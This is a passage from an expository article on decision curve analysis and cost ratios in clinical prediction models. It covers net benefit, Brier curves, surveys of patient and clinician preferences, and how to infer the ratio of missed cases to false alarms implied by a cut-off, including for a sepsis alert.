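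A model's curve can also fall below a reference line because its probabilities are wrong. A model that overestimates risk flags too many healthy patients and may do worse than treating no one. If it underestimates risk, it leaves too many sick patients untreated and may do worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a British study in which the Framingham model of cardiovascular risk had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off.

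At high thresholds, decision curves tend to lie close together near zero and are hard to tell apart. Hoessly suggests plotting the positive predictive value at each threshold next to the decision curve. Wherever that value is higher than the threshold, using the model is better than treating no one.

### When the test itself does harm

The calculation so far ignores the harm and expense of the test itself. In decision theory, the strategy with the highest expected utility is best even if its lead is tiny, but a tiny lead may not justify an invasive or expensive procedure. Vickers and Elkin therefore allowed a deduction called test harm. The analyst asks doctors how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracts the reciprocal of their answer from the net benefit at every threshold.

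Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model that requires an MRI scan. If doctors would perform no more than about 30 scans to find one high-grade cancer, the test harm is 1 / 30, or 0.033. This is the harm of testing, T, from the earlier threshold formulas, divided by B. In the biopsy example at a 10% threshold, it would lower the test's net benefit from 0.030 to −0.003, making the test worse than biopsying everyone or biopsying no one. A blood test that doctors would willingly give to 1,000 men to find one cancer would lower net benefit by only 0.001.

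The 2019 guide also allows an informal judgment. A hospital can ask whether it is worth testing 1,000 men to avoid the equivalent of 270 unnecessary biopsies, which depends on what the test involves.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists use a related graph called a cost curve, which plots expected loss, so that lower is better. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, compare decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve. Its horizontal axis is the same threshold probability, and its height is:

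Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − p) × FN / n + p × FP / n]

FN is the number of false negatives. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score, a common measure of the error in a model's probabilities.

In the biopsy example, the test's Brier loss at a 10% threshold is 0.126, compared with 0.180 for biopsy for all. At 5% the figures are 0.123 and 0.090. The ranking reverses, as it did for net benefit. Millard and Flach show that the two measures pick the same winner at any given threshold, because one is a simple function of the other:

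net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − p))

Net benefit and Brier loss can disagree when a reader compares results at different thresholds. Net benefit always gives a true positive a value of 1 and increases the penalty for a false positive as the threshold rises. In Brier loss, the penalties for a false positive and a missed case always add up to 2, so a higher threshold makes a false positive count for more and a missed case count for less. Millard and Flach illustrate the difference with two models and 100 patients. At a 10% threshold, the better model correctly classifies ten more of the sick patients. At a 90% threshold, it correctly classifies ten more of the healthy ones. Its advantage in Brier loss is the same at both thresholds, but its advantage in net benefit is 0.1 at the 10% threshold and 0.9 at the 90% threshold.

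Millard and Flach originally concluded that differences in Brier loss, unlike differences in net benefit, can be compared across thresholds. In a revised version, written with two more colleagues, they no longer claim this advantage for Brier loss. They found that each measure relies on an assumption about why thresholds differ, and that each assumption holds only in very specific circumstances.

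Suppose one man has a higher threshold than another only because a biopsy would be riskier for him. A true positive is then worth the same to both men, which is the assumption behind net benefit. If his threshold is instead higher because he is old and has fewer years of life to gain, a true positive is worth less to him, and the same net benefit represents a smaller improvement in health. Unless the analyst knows which explanation applies, it is safer to read a decision curve vertically, comparing strategies at one threshold at a time.

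### The dispute over confidence intervals

Researchers calculate net benefit from a sample of patients, and another sample would give a different figure. Suppose the biopsy study had included only 200 men. At a 10% threshold, the best estimate of the test's advantage over biopsying every man would still be 270 unnecessary biopsies avoided per 1,000 men, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60 extra biopsies to about 600 avoided. Statisticians disagree about how much a hospital should consider an interval like this.

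In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not affect the choice of strategy. They imagine someone who has to get home for an appointment and has data on two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. That person should take the faster route even if the difference is not statistically significant, because they have to take one of the buses and the data give no reason to prefer the slower one. A urologist who sees a patient tomorrow is in a similar position. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

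In their 2008 paper, Vickers and colleagues wrote that clinicians might reasonably want to be sure a model was unlikely to make outcomes worse before giving up an accepted practice, such as treating every patient. Hoessly advises researchers to show the uncertainty in net benefit in any case, since the observed value depends partly on chance.

When models are tested on the same patients, overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence against a difference between them, because a sample that raises one model's net benefit will often raise the others' too. Applied researchers sometimes treat overlap as a reason to suspend judgment. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, compared six models on the same patients. One had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit across thresholds from 10% to 60%, but the paper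 recommends caution about its apparent superiority because its confidence band overlapped the other curves. An interval for the difference in net benefit between two models would have been more informative.

The bus argument is sound when someone has to choose now and can easily change the choice later. It fits less well when a hospital must buy software and retrain staff before it can use a model, because the hospital could wait for a larger study. But the hospital can estimate the cost of switching and the value of waiting. Requiring a statistically significant difference takes account of neither, and would often favour the existing practice merely because the study was small.

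### Common misreadings

Several recent papers draw unsupported conclusions from the shape of a decision curve. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports that its model had the highest net benefit at low thresholds, and suggests that it may be especially valuable for identifying people at risk early. But any useful model has its highest net benefit at low thresholds, where false positives carry almost no weight. Treating everyone also does well there, so a high net benefit in that range doesn't show that the model is especially useful.

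*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) evaluates a model that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. It reports the best net benefit at a threshold of about 0.5 and infers that the model is most useful at the default cut-off. That cut-off suits only a doctor who considers a missed metastasis no worse than a false alarm. The threshold at which a model's net benefit most exceeds that of both reference strategies doesn't show which cut-off to use either. For a well-calibrated model, that threshold equals the prevalence, so it depends on how common the disease was in the study, not on how bad it is to miss a case.

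Another paper, *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, defines the reasonable range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses the two reference lines. This is circular, because the model is better than both reference strategies in that interval by definition. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) illustrates the damage this mistake could do with a model for deciding on cancer biopsies that appears useful at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors typically biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where using the model would do harm compared with biopsying everyone.

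Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, examined 50 papers that used decision curves and found that 54% did not select an appropriate range of thresholds. Half did not smooth their curves. Statisticians disagree about whether they should, because smoothing removes random jumps but also hides part of the data.

A more serious omission is failing to make clear whether the decision curve was corrected for overfitting. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the data used to build it, so it looks better on those data than it will on new patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 sets of random numbers in 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease. Tested on the same patients, the model will typically have an AUC of about 0.70, although random numbers predict nothing. Among the reviewed studies that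 corrected for overfitting when they validated a model on their own data, 61% did not make clear whether they had also corrected the curve.

Capogrosso and Vickers found that 92% of the papers interpreted their results correctly, and concluded that the method is clear and intuitive. But the guide Vickers and two colleagues published the same year describes widespread confusion, including speakers who presented a decision curve and then admitted they did not understand it. The 92% figure is also only partly reassuring, because an author can correctly identify the highest curve at thresholds that no doctor would use.

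A decision curve drawn over a sensible range of thresholds lets a reader judge whether a model is useful to people with particular preferences. It cannot show which preferences the model's decisions reflect, because the analyst supplies the threshold. The biopsy test flags the same 130 men whether the urologist reading the graph has a threshold of 5% or 20%. An AI that recommended biopsies for those 130 men, without stating any probabilities, would have the same curve however it weighed missed cases against false alarms.

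## Which weighting clinicians, patients and institutions endorse

People have to set the threshold, because a model's test data do not show how bad it is to miss a case. Wynants and colleagues list the belief that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data as one of three common myths. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients is 31%. Another popular choice, the share of study patients who had cancer, gives 41%. Both imply that missing an ovarian cancer is at most about twice as bad as an unnecessary operation. Based on the harms Wynants and colleagues estimated, it is 16 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 6%. The model misses 17% of cancers at the 41% threshold, compared with 2% at 6%.

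They also call it a myth that risk groups are more useful than individual percentages. With a threshold of 31%, a woman with a 30% risk of cancer would count as "low-risk", and without the percentage she could not apply her own threshold. They make an exception for emergencies, when there is little time to deliberate. The remaining myth is that the threshold is part of the model. Doctors can use the same model to decide on surgery or on an MRI scan, and the scan justifies a lower threshold because it does less harm.

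### Asking for a number

The simplest way to obtain a ratio is to ask how many unnecessary interventions someone would tolerate to find one case. Wynants and colleagues recommend asking for a sensible upper and lower bound. In the ovarian cancer example, a risk-averse person might tolerate more than 16 unnecessary operations to find one cancer, which would justify a threshold of 1% instead of 6%. For severe illnesses the threshold rarely exceeds 50%, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

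The answer can mislead if the person is thinking of an average. At the low cut-off in the invented clinic, 235 patients receive treatment and 45 of them are sick, or about five treatments per case. But finding the last five cases by lowering the cut-off took 100 extra treatments, or 20 per case. A doctor who is content with this clinic might say "five treatments per case", and an analyst would convert that into a threshold of 20%, even though the clinic treats patients whose risk is about 5%.

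Whether the question is about cases or deaths also matters. Schwartz and colleagues surveyed American women about mammography in 2000. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of the women considered 500 or more false positives per life saved reasonable, and 37% would have accepted 10,000. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) describes the same result as 500 false positives per missed cancer. If finding a cancer early prevented a death in one case out of five, 500 false positives per life saved would equal 100 per cancer found, if deaths were the only harm counted.

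Most such figures are minimums. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 studies for a Canadian guideline panel and concluded, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. It had no evidence on an upper limit. In a European survey described in *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, over 60% of 1,018 women accepted a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, which is only about seven false alarms per cancer. The women may well have accepted more.

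Researchers can also describe a patient and ask whether participants would want tests in that situation. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues did this in *Preferences for cancer investigation*, asking people attending primary care about bowel, lung and pancreatic cancer. HuffPost's *Cancer Patients 'Want More Tests For Early Detection And Peace Of Mind'* reports that 88% of the 3,649 participants, all over 40, wanted tests even at a 1% risk of cancer. The threshold for that 88% was therefore 1% or lower, a ratio of at least 99:1. The proportion rose only slightly at higher risks, which suggests that many participants wanted to know whether they had cancer however low the risk.

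### Making people choose

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few respects, and researchers calculate how much of one feature people will give up for another. Boone and colleagues ran one on CT colonography, a scan that screens for bowel cancer. A false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between a standard scan with 85% sensitivity and an "enhanced" one with 95%. Since 0.2% of people screened have bowel cancer, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people. The enhanced scan's specificity varied between questions from 95% down to 10%, and the researchers recorded the largest drop each participant would accept.

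The median was 45 percentage points, or 2,250 extra false positives for one more cancer. Other questions concerned polyps, growths that can turn into cancer and that a quarter of people screened have. There the median was 15 points, or 6 extra false positives for one more polyp. (This figure applies the 15 points to all 5,000 people. Applied only to the 3,750 without polyps, they give 4.5.)

Taken literally, these answers mean that missing a cancer is 375 times as bad as missing a polyp. Participants accepted a drop in specificity only three times as large for cancer, and the remaining factor of 125 comes from polyps being 125 times as common. Some participants may have intended a ratio this large, since the researchers showed them numbers of patients as well as percentages. But anyone who reacted mainly to the percentages would have produced a similar gap without intending it.

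The options offered also limited the answers. The smallest trade for cancer was 250 extra false positives, so a participant with a ratio of 16:1 had to refuse every trade. The largest was 4,250, which a quarter of participants accepted. About a third of those who accepted every trade changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the harms.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer and no screening at all. The programmes differed in cancers and deaths prevented, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses (cancers found and treated that would never have caused harm). Deaths prevented influenced people's choices most. The statistical weights were −0.022 for each false negative and −0.002 for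 each false positive, a ratio of about 11:1. Because the published weights are rounded, the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 9:1 to 15:1.

That average conceals large differences. Dennison and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts participants into groups that choose in similar ways, and found three groups in each of their two samples:

- About two-thirds of participants wanted screening almost regardless of its results. The model predicted that they would choose it with a probability above 76% in one sample and 92% in the other, even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths.
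- About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. They would probably accept a programme like bowel screening, but not one like breast or cervical screening.
- The remaining 8–10% had no clear priorities and would probably decline all of these programmes.

The largest group seems to value screening for its own sake, perhaps for reassurance, and a cost ratio cannot represent that preference. Some people may also have misunderstood the task. Most found it difficult, and the researchers had removed three comprehension questions because participants found them intimidating. The model also predicted actual behaviour poorly. It put attendance at breast screening between 9% and 50%, whereas about 70% of those invited in England attend.

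Hall and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 250 women aged 40 to 80 in England and Wales. To avoid one death from ovarian cancer, the women would accept an average of 205 false positives or 2.59 false negatives. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 79 false positives per false negative. In the survey, the researchers explained that about 3% of false positives lead to unnecessary surgery, so 205 would lead to about six needless operations. They did not mention that such surgery can cause serious complications.

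The ratios of 11:1 and 79:1 both understate the full harm of a missed cancer, because participants valued deaths separately. The difference between the two ratios may be due in large part to the ranges of errors the researchers chose. Dennison and colleagues offered at most 500 false positives and 50 false negatives per 1,000 people, a ratio of 10:1. Hall and colleagues offered at most 4,000 and 20 per 10,000, a ratio of 200:1. People who gave the two errors roughly equal attention would have produced very different ratios in the two surveys.

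*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a choice experiment with Australian women, mentions two further weaknesses of the method. Answers can shift towards the figures researchers present, and people may choose differently when the decision is real.

### Regret scales

Regret scales do not use numbers of patients. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes a web tool for decisions about hospice care. The patient rates regret of omission and regret of commission on separate scales from 0 to 100, illustrated with drawings of faces like those in pain questionnaires. A patient who rates regret of omission at 80 and regret of commission at 20 has a ratio of 4:1 and a threshold of 20%. Doctors answer a separate set of questions.

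*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* recommends such scales over two older methods, the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In the standard gamble, people state what risk of death they would accept to escape a state of ill health. In the time trade-off, they state how many years of life they would give up to escape it. Both methods take longer, are harder to understand and can give biased results.

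But a scale that ends at 100 cannot record very high ratios. Someone who marks 100 for a missed cancer and 10 for a needless biopsy gets a ratio of 10:1, even if they would accept hundreds of biopsies in a choice experiment. Near the bottom of the scale, a single point can double the ratio, from 50:1 (100 against 2) to 100:1 (100 against 1). Regret scales and direct questions can also give different results. The Rwandan health professionals described earlier stated a far higher threshold for treating tuberculosis than the one calculated with their regret included.

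### Thresholds in guidelines and protocols

An institution endorses a ratio when it adopts a threshold. Such a threshold is the easiest standard for an auditor to find, and it has the authority of a policy that doctors already follow. (Doctors' actual decisions also imply a ratio, but not necessarily one they would endorse.)

However, guidelines can contradict each other. Wynants and colleagues note that two American heart associations lowered the thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a national task force later raised them. According to analyses of benefits and harms that they cite, even the higher threshold was too low.

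Some thresholds reflect convenience more than anyone's values. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of memorable cut-offs in hospital records. For example, two illness-severity scores use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Among intensive care patients, the risk of death rose with creatinine up to about that level and then fell, while the use of dialysis-type treatment increased. The researchers suggest that some patients with lower levels might also have benefited from the treatment. Their data cannot prove this, because patients with different creatinine levels may differ in other ways.

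A cut-off on a blood test such as creatinine is not a probability, so to convert it into a cost ratio, an auditor must find out how likely patients at that level are to need the treatment.

### Patients compared with clinicians

Boone and colleagues found that patients would accept a median of 4,250 extra false positives to detect one more cancer, while professionals would accept 1,250. For one more polyp, the medians were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals. When the trade-off was for cancer, 38% of patients accepted every trade they were offered, compared with 6% of professionals.

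Plumb, Boone and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of Extracolonic Pathologic Findings with CT Colonography*, found a wider gap. CT colonography also shows organs outside the bowel, where it might reveal one curable cancer in every 600 people. The researchers asked 52 patients and 50 professionals how many false alarms they would accept to find that cancer. When a false alarm led to an invasive procedure such as a biopsy or surgery, the median professional accepted 30, while the median patient accepted the maximum of 599. When it led only to another scan, professionals accepted 240. The ratio that the same professionals accept for the same disease can therefore vary considerably with what happens after a false alarm.

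In one scenario, the invasive tests carried a risk of death equal to the chance of finding a cancer, yet 23 patients and one professional still wanted the wider scan. Plumb and colleagues report that many patients could not give up the belief that early diagnosis is always better.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Plumb and colleagues told patients to choose for themselves or someone close to them, and professionals to choose for a screening programme. The patients were also older, with a median age of 64.5 years compared with 29.5 for the professionals. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to professionals' medical knowledge, but their design cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of age or the wording of the task.

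### Whether the ratios work as policy

Converting the answers to threshold probabilities makes them easier to judge:

| Source | Who answered, and about what | False positives accepted per missed case avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | Patients, bowel cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Boone and colleagues | Professionals, bowel cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Boone and colleagues | Patients, polyps | 22 | 4% |
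| Boone and colleagues | Professionals, polyps | 6 | 14% |
| Plumb and colleagues | Patients, invasive tests | More than 599 | Below 0.2% |
| Plumb and colleagues | Professionals, invasive tests | 30 | 3% |
| Banks and colleagues | Primary-care patients, cancer tests | At least 99 | 1% or lower |
| Hall and colleagues | Women, ovarian screening | 79 (deaths valued separately) | 1.3% |
| Dennison and colleagues | UK public, unnamed cancer | 11 (deaths valued separately) | 8% |

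The patients' ratio for bowel cancer would make the scan pointless. After a clear result from the standard scan, a person's risk of cancer is still about 1 in 3,200. A ratio of 4,250:1 justifies a colonoscopy at any risk above 1 in 4,251, so by that ratio everyone should have one whatever the scan shows. Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found, and early detection doesn't always save the patient. The patients probably wouldn't endorse this policy if someone explained it to them. Under the professionals' ratio of 1,250:1, the scan is still useful because a clear result brings the risk below their threshold.

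A ratio of hundreds of false positives per death prevented is more credible for breast screening, depending on how long the distress lasts. Pillay and colleagues estimate that a false positive lowers quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). If a loss of 0.04 lasts a month, 500 false positives add up to the equivalent of 1.7 years of healthy life lost, which is small compared with the benefit of preventing a death. If it lasts three years, the total is 60 years. The systematic review of women's values cites two European studies that found psychological effects three years later, but also an American one in which anxiety had gone within a year. These calculations don't include money or the physical harm of biopsies.

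### Errors that people would accept from an AI

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Danish radiology department after a new AI misread its first patient's knee X-ray. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but 6.8% from an AI. In an earlier test, the AI had made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10–14%. The poll was informal, and the researchers excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from the AI.

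Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, cared far more about the error rate and the presence of a second checker than about whether a human or an AI decided, according to *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*.

An acceptable error rate does not specify how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, however. Lenskjold and colleagues did not distinguish the two, and an AI could stay within 6.8% by making only one kind of error. Asking an AI to make fewer mistakes is asking for more accurate predictions, and it does not settle the weighting either. Unless people say otherwise, an auditor can reasonably apply the weighting they endorse for human decisions, because a missed cancer harms the patient equally whether a clinician or an AI overlooked it.

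### Whose ratio, and why a range

Boone and colleagues give a case for using clinicians' values, because clinicians order the tests and best understand their advantages and drawbacks, and a case for using the public's values, because the public undergoes the tests and pays for them. Wynants and colleagues say that patients' views ultimately matter more.

Clinicians' knowledge gives them authority over facts, such as how often a colonoscopy perforates the bowel, but less authority over how much a patient should mind that risk. If patients accept many false alarms per extra case found because they underestimate the harms, the remedy is to inform them and ask again.

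Payers have a stronger claim to a say in the weighting where false alarms affect other people. The patients in Plumb and colleagues' experiment used the National Health Service, which doesn't charge them directly, and the experiment left out costs. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false positive also delays treatment for someone who needs it. A hospital has to consider that delay even though a patient choosing for themselves has little reason to.

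The average of 2,250 false positives per bowel cancer gives patients and professionals equal weight but represents neither group well. The middle half of professionals answered between 750 and 2,250, while three-quarters of patients answered 2,750 or more. Reporting a range for each named group preserves this difference. It also allows for how much the method of asking can affect answers, and for changes in treatment that would make a single number out of date.

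A range of ratios is often precise enough for a decision. In the invented clinic, the original cut-off does the least harm at every ratio from 7.6:1 to 19:1. If doctors there endorse 9:1 and patients 16:1, both groups can still accept the original cut-off.

Suppose instead that the payer endorses 5:1 and the patients 30:1. The payer would prefer the high cut-off and the patients the low one. The high cut-off does avoidable harm equivalent to 279 false alarms per 1,000 people by the patients' ratio, and the low cut-off does avoidable harm equivalent to 96 by the payer's. The original cut-off is neither side's first choice, but its avoidable harm is only 26 by the payer's ratio and 55 by the patients'. It is a reasonable compromise if both sides consider a false alarm about equally bad.

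## The weighting implied by a model's cut-off

Once a group has endorsed a range of ratios, an auditor needs to know which ratio the AI acts on. The ratio is easiest to find for software that gives each patient a score and acts whenever the score reaches a fixed cut-off. Systems that give a decision without a score need a different method. Hospitals often do not choose the cut-off for the software they use. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of twelve studies of mammography software, found that all but one used either the vendor's default cut-off or a cut-off that researchers had set in advance on separate data.

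### When the score is a probability

If the scores are calibrated, the cut-off is the threshold probability, so a cut-off of 10% implies that a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues prove in their critique of evaluation metrics that no other cut-off on a calibrated model does less harm for someone who weighs the two errors this way. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the model only has to be calibrated at the cut-off itself, so a model that confuses risks of 40% and 60% can still support good decisions at a cut-off of 10%.

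Many scores look like probabilities but are not. The same paper notes that developers often train medical models on data with a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees. Suppose half the patients in the training data had the disease, but only 5% of the clinic's patients do. A score of 0.5 meant even odds in the training data. The clinic has 19 healthy patients for every sick one, so the same score there means odds of 1 to 19, a risk of 5%. A default cut-off of 0.5 therefore implies a ratio of 19:1 in the clinic, rather than the 1:1 it would imply if the score were a true probability.

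### Reading the ratio from the ROC curve

An auditor can avoid this problem by using the ROC curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The slope of the curve at the cut-off is the rise in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-positive rate when a clinic lowers the cut-off slightly. At 5% prevalence, one percentage point of the false-positive rate represents 19 times as many people as one point of sensitivity. If the slope is 2, each extra case found therefore costs 19 / 2 = 9.5 extra false alarms. A clinic that stops at that point behaves as if 9.5:1 were its break-even rate. In general:

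implied ratio = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) / slope

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) credit Rousson and Zumbrunn with showing in 2011 that net benefit is highest where the slope of the ROC curve equals a value determined by the prevalence and the threshold. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) state the same rule in terms of harm and benefit in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*.

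Multiplying the slope by the odds of disease in the population also gives the odds of disease for patients at the cut-off, and therefore their true risk. An auditor who has patients' records can check this risk directly. If one in ten of the patients who scored just above the cut-off turned out to have the disease, the implied ratio is about 9:1, regardless of the number the software reported for them.

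Published evaluations rarely give the exact slope, but a few points on the curve are enough to set bounds. Suppose the prevalence is 5% and a vendor chose point A from three possible operating points. Per 1,000 patients:

| Point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65% | 95% | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| A | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 |
| B | 88% | 80% | 44 | 190 |

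B would find 4 more cases than A for 95 more false alarms, or about 24 false alarms per case. By rejecting B, the vendor treated a missed case as at most 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A finds 7.5 more cases than C for 47.5 more false alarms, or about 6 per case, so by choosing A over C the vendor treated a missed case as at least 6 times as bad. Choosing A implies a ratio of harm between about 6:1 and 24:1, or a threshold between roughly 4% and 14%. The formula gives the same bounds, using slopes of 3 between C and A and 0.8 between A and B.

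The bounds depend on which alternatives the cut-off is compared with. The original cut-off in the invented clinic had the same sensitivity and specificity as A, but it implied a ratio between 7.6:1 and 19:1 because its neighbours on the curve were closer.

When a study reports a single operating point, comparing it with treating no one and treating everyone gives bounds on the implied weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm, as it did for the biopsy test. At A, raising 95 false alarms to find 40 cases implies a ratio of at least 2.4:1, and leaving 855 healthy patients and 10 sick ones untreated implies a ratio of at most 85.5:1. This range is wide, but it can rule out a claim about what the software does.

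Published results sometimes cover two cut-offs for the same product. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists two for an index that flags patients who may be near the end of life. In a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, 2.7% had the outcome. Sensitivity was 57% and specificity 88% at a cut-off of 15, while at a cut-off of 45 sensitivity was 23% and specificity 98%. The slope between these two points is 3.4, which at this prevalence puts the dividing line at about 11:1. A hospital that uses 15 rather than 45 therefore behaves as though missing such a patient were at least 11 times as bad as flagging someone by mistake.

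Some operating points are not optimal at any ratio. If A had a sensitivity of only 72%, preferring it to C would require a ratio of at least 13.6:1, while preferring it to B would require one of at most 11.9:1. No ratio meets both conditions, so either B or C would be better whatever the clinic's values. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that the best operating points lie on the convex hull of the ROC curve, which is the outline of a string stretched over the top of the curve. Smits's claim that every chosen cut-off is optimal for some ratio is therefore true only of points on the hull.

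The formula must use the prevalence among the patients on whom the clinic uses the software. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested a product on 318 breasts with cancer and 882 without. Lowering the cut-off from 10.5 to 4.5 found about 15 more cancers and raised 77 more false alarms, or about 5 for each additional cancer found. But cancer was far more common in this test set than in ordinary screening. If 0.6% of breasts had cancer, the same change would raise about 300 false alarms for each additional cancer found, so a developer who relied on the test set would underestimate this ratio by a factor of 60.

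### What common tuning rules imply

Developers often choose a cut-off by maximising a measure of performance. Each rule implies a ratio, and most of those ratios depend on how common the disease is. The table applies four rules to the vendor's three points.

| Rule | Point chosen | Implied ratio at 5% prevalence | Implied ratio at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | C | 1:1 | 1:1 |
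| Highest Youden index | A | 19:1 | 99:1 |
| Highest F1 | C | 3:1 | 9:1 |
| Sensitivity of at least 80%, with the fewest false alarms | A | 6:1 to 24:1 | 33:1 to 124:1 |

Of the rules here, only accuracy keeps the same ratio. Point C has the highest accuracy of the three, 93.5% at a prevalence of 5%.

The Youden index is highest where the slope is 1, so the implied ratio is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence and the threshold equals the prevalence. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. At 5% prevalence, one point of sensitivity corresponds to half a patient per 1,000 and one point of specificity to 9.5 patients. Smits points out that a missed case and a false alarm count equally only when half the population is sick. However, Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable, and *Context‐Specific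 Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeated this in 2026.

Smits defends the index in some settings. When a disease is rare, a positive screening test may lead only to a doctor's appointment, so a high ratio is reasonable. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure, which justifies a lower ratio. But by that reasoning, the ratio should depend on what happens after a positive result. Halving the prevalence from 1% to 0.5% would double the Youden ratio even if patients went to the same appointment.

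Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, selects the same cut-off as the Youden index. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) lists it among popular measures that do not comply with decision theory. Within one population, balanced accuracy corresponds to a fixed cost ratio, so the objection matters mainly when someone compares populations or moves a model between them. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker in case of complex distributions* describes a generalised Youden index that avoids this problem by multiplying specificity by (1 − prevalence) / prevalence and dividing it by the cost ratio before adding sensitivity. For a clinic with 5% prevalence that endorses a cost ratio of 5:1, the generalised index is highest at cut-off C instead of A.

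The ratio behind F1 also depends on how good the model is. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged patients plus the number of sick patients. Flagging one more patient with a risk of q adds, on average, 2q to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1, so the threshold is half the highest F1 that the model can reach. At C, F1 is 0.5, so the threshold is 25% and the ratio is 3:1. A worse model that could reach only 0.2 would have a threshold of 10% and a ratio of 9:1. If the developer improved that model and again tuned it to maximize F1, a missed case would count for less. F1 can never imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss, because its threshold cannot exceed 50%.

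A developer who sets a sensitivity target accepts as many false alarms as it takes to reach it, so the implied weighting of missed cases against false alarms depends on the prevalence and on the slope of the ROC curve at that point. With a quota, such as flagging the 50 patients with the highest scores, the weighting depends on who else is in the queue.

Some researchers instead set the cut-off so that the number of flagged patients matches the number of sick ones, which makes missed cases and false alarms about equally frequent. This does not imply that the two errors are weighted equally. The high cut-off in the invented clinic led to 20 missed cases and 19 false alarms, yet it is the best of the clinic's three cut-offs whenever a missed case counts for up to 7.6 times as much as a false alarm.

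### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

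*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

The model's scores are not probabilities, so a cut-off of 25 does not imply the 3:1 weighting of missed cases to false alarms that a 25% risk threshold would. Only 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so a hospital that endorsed 3:1 would do better to ignore the alerts. Among unflagged patients, 1.5% developed sepsis, and the two rates together put the implied ratio between 6:1 and 66:1.

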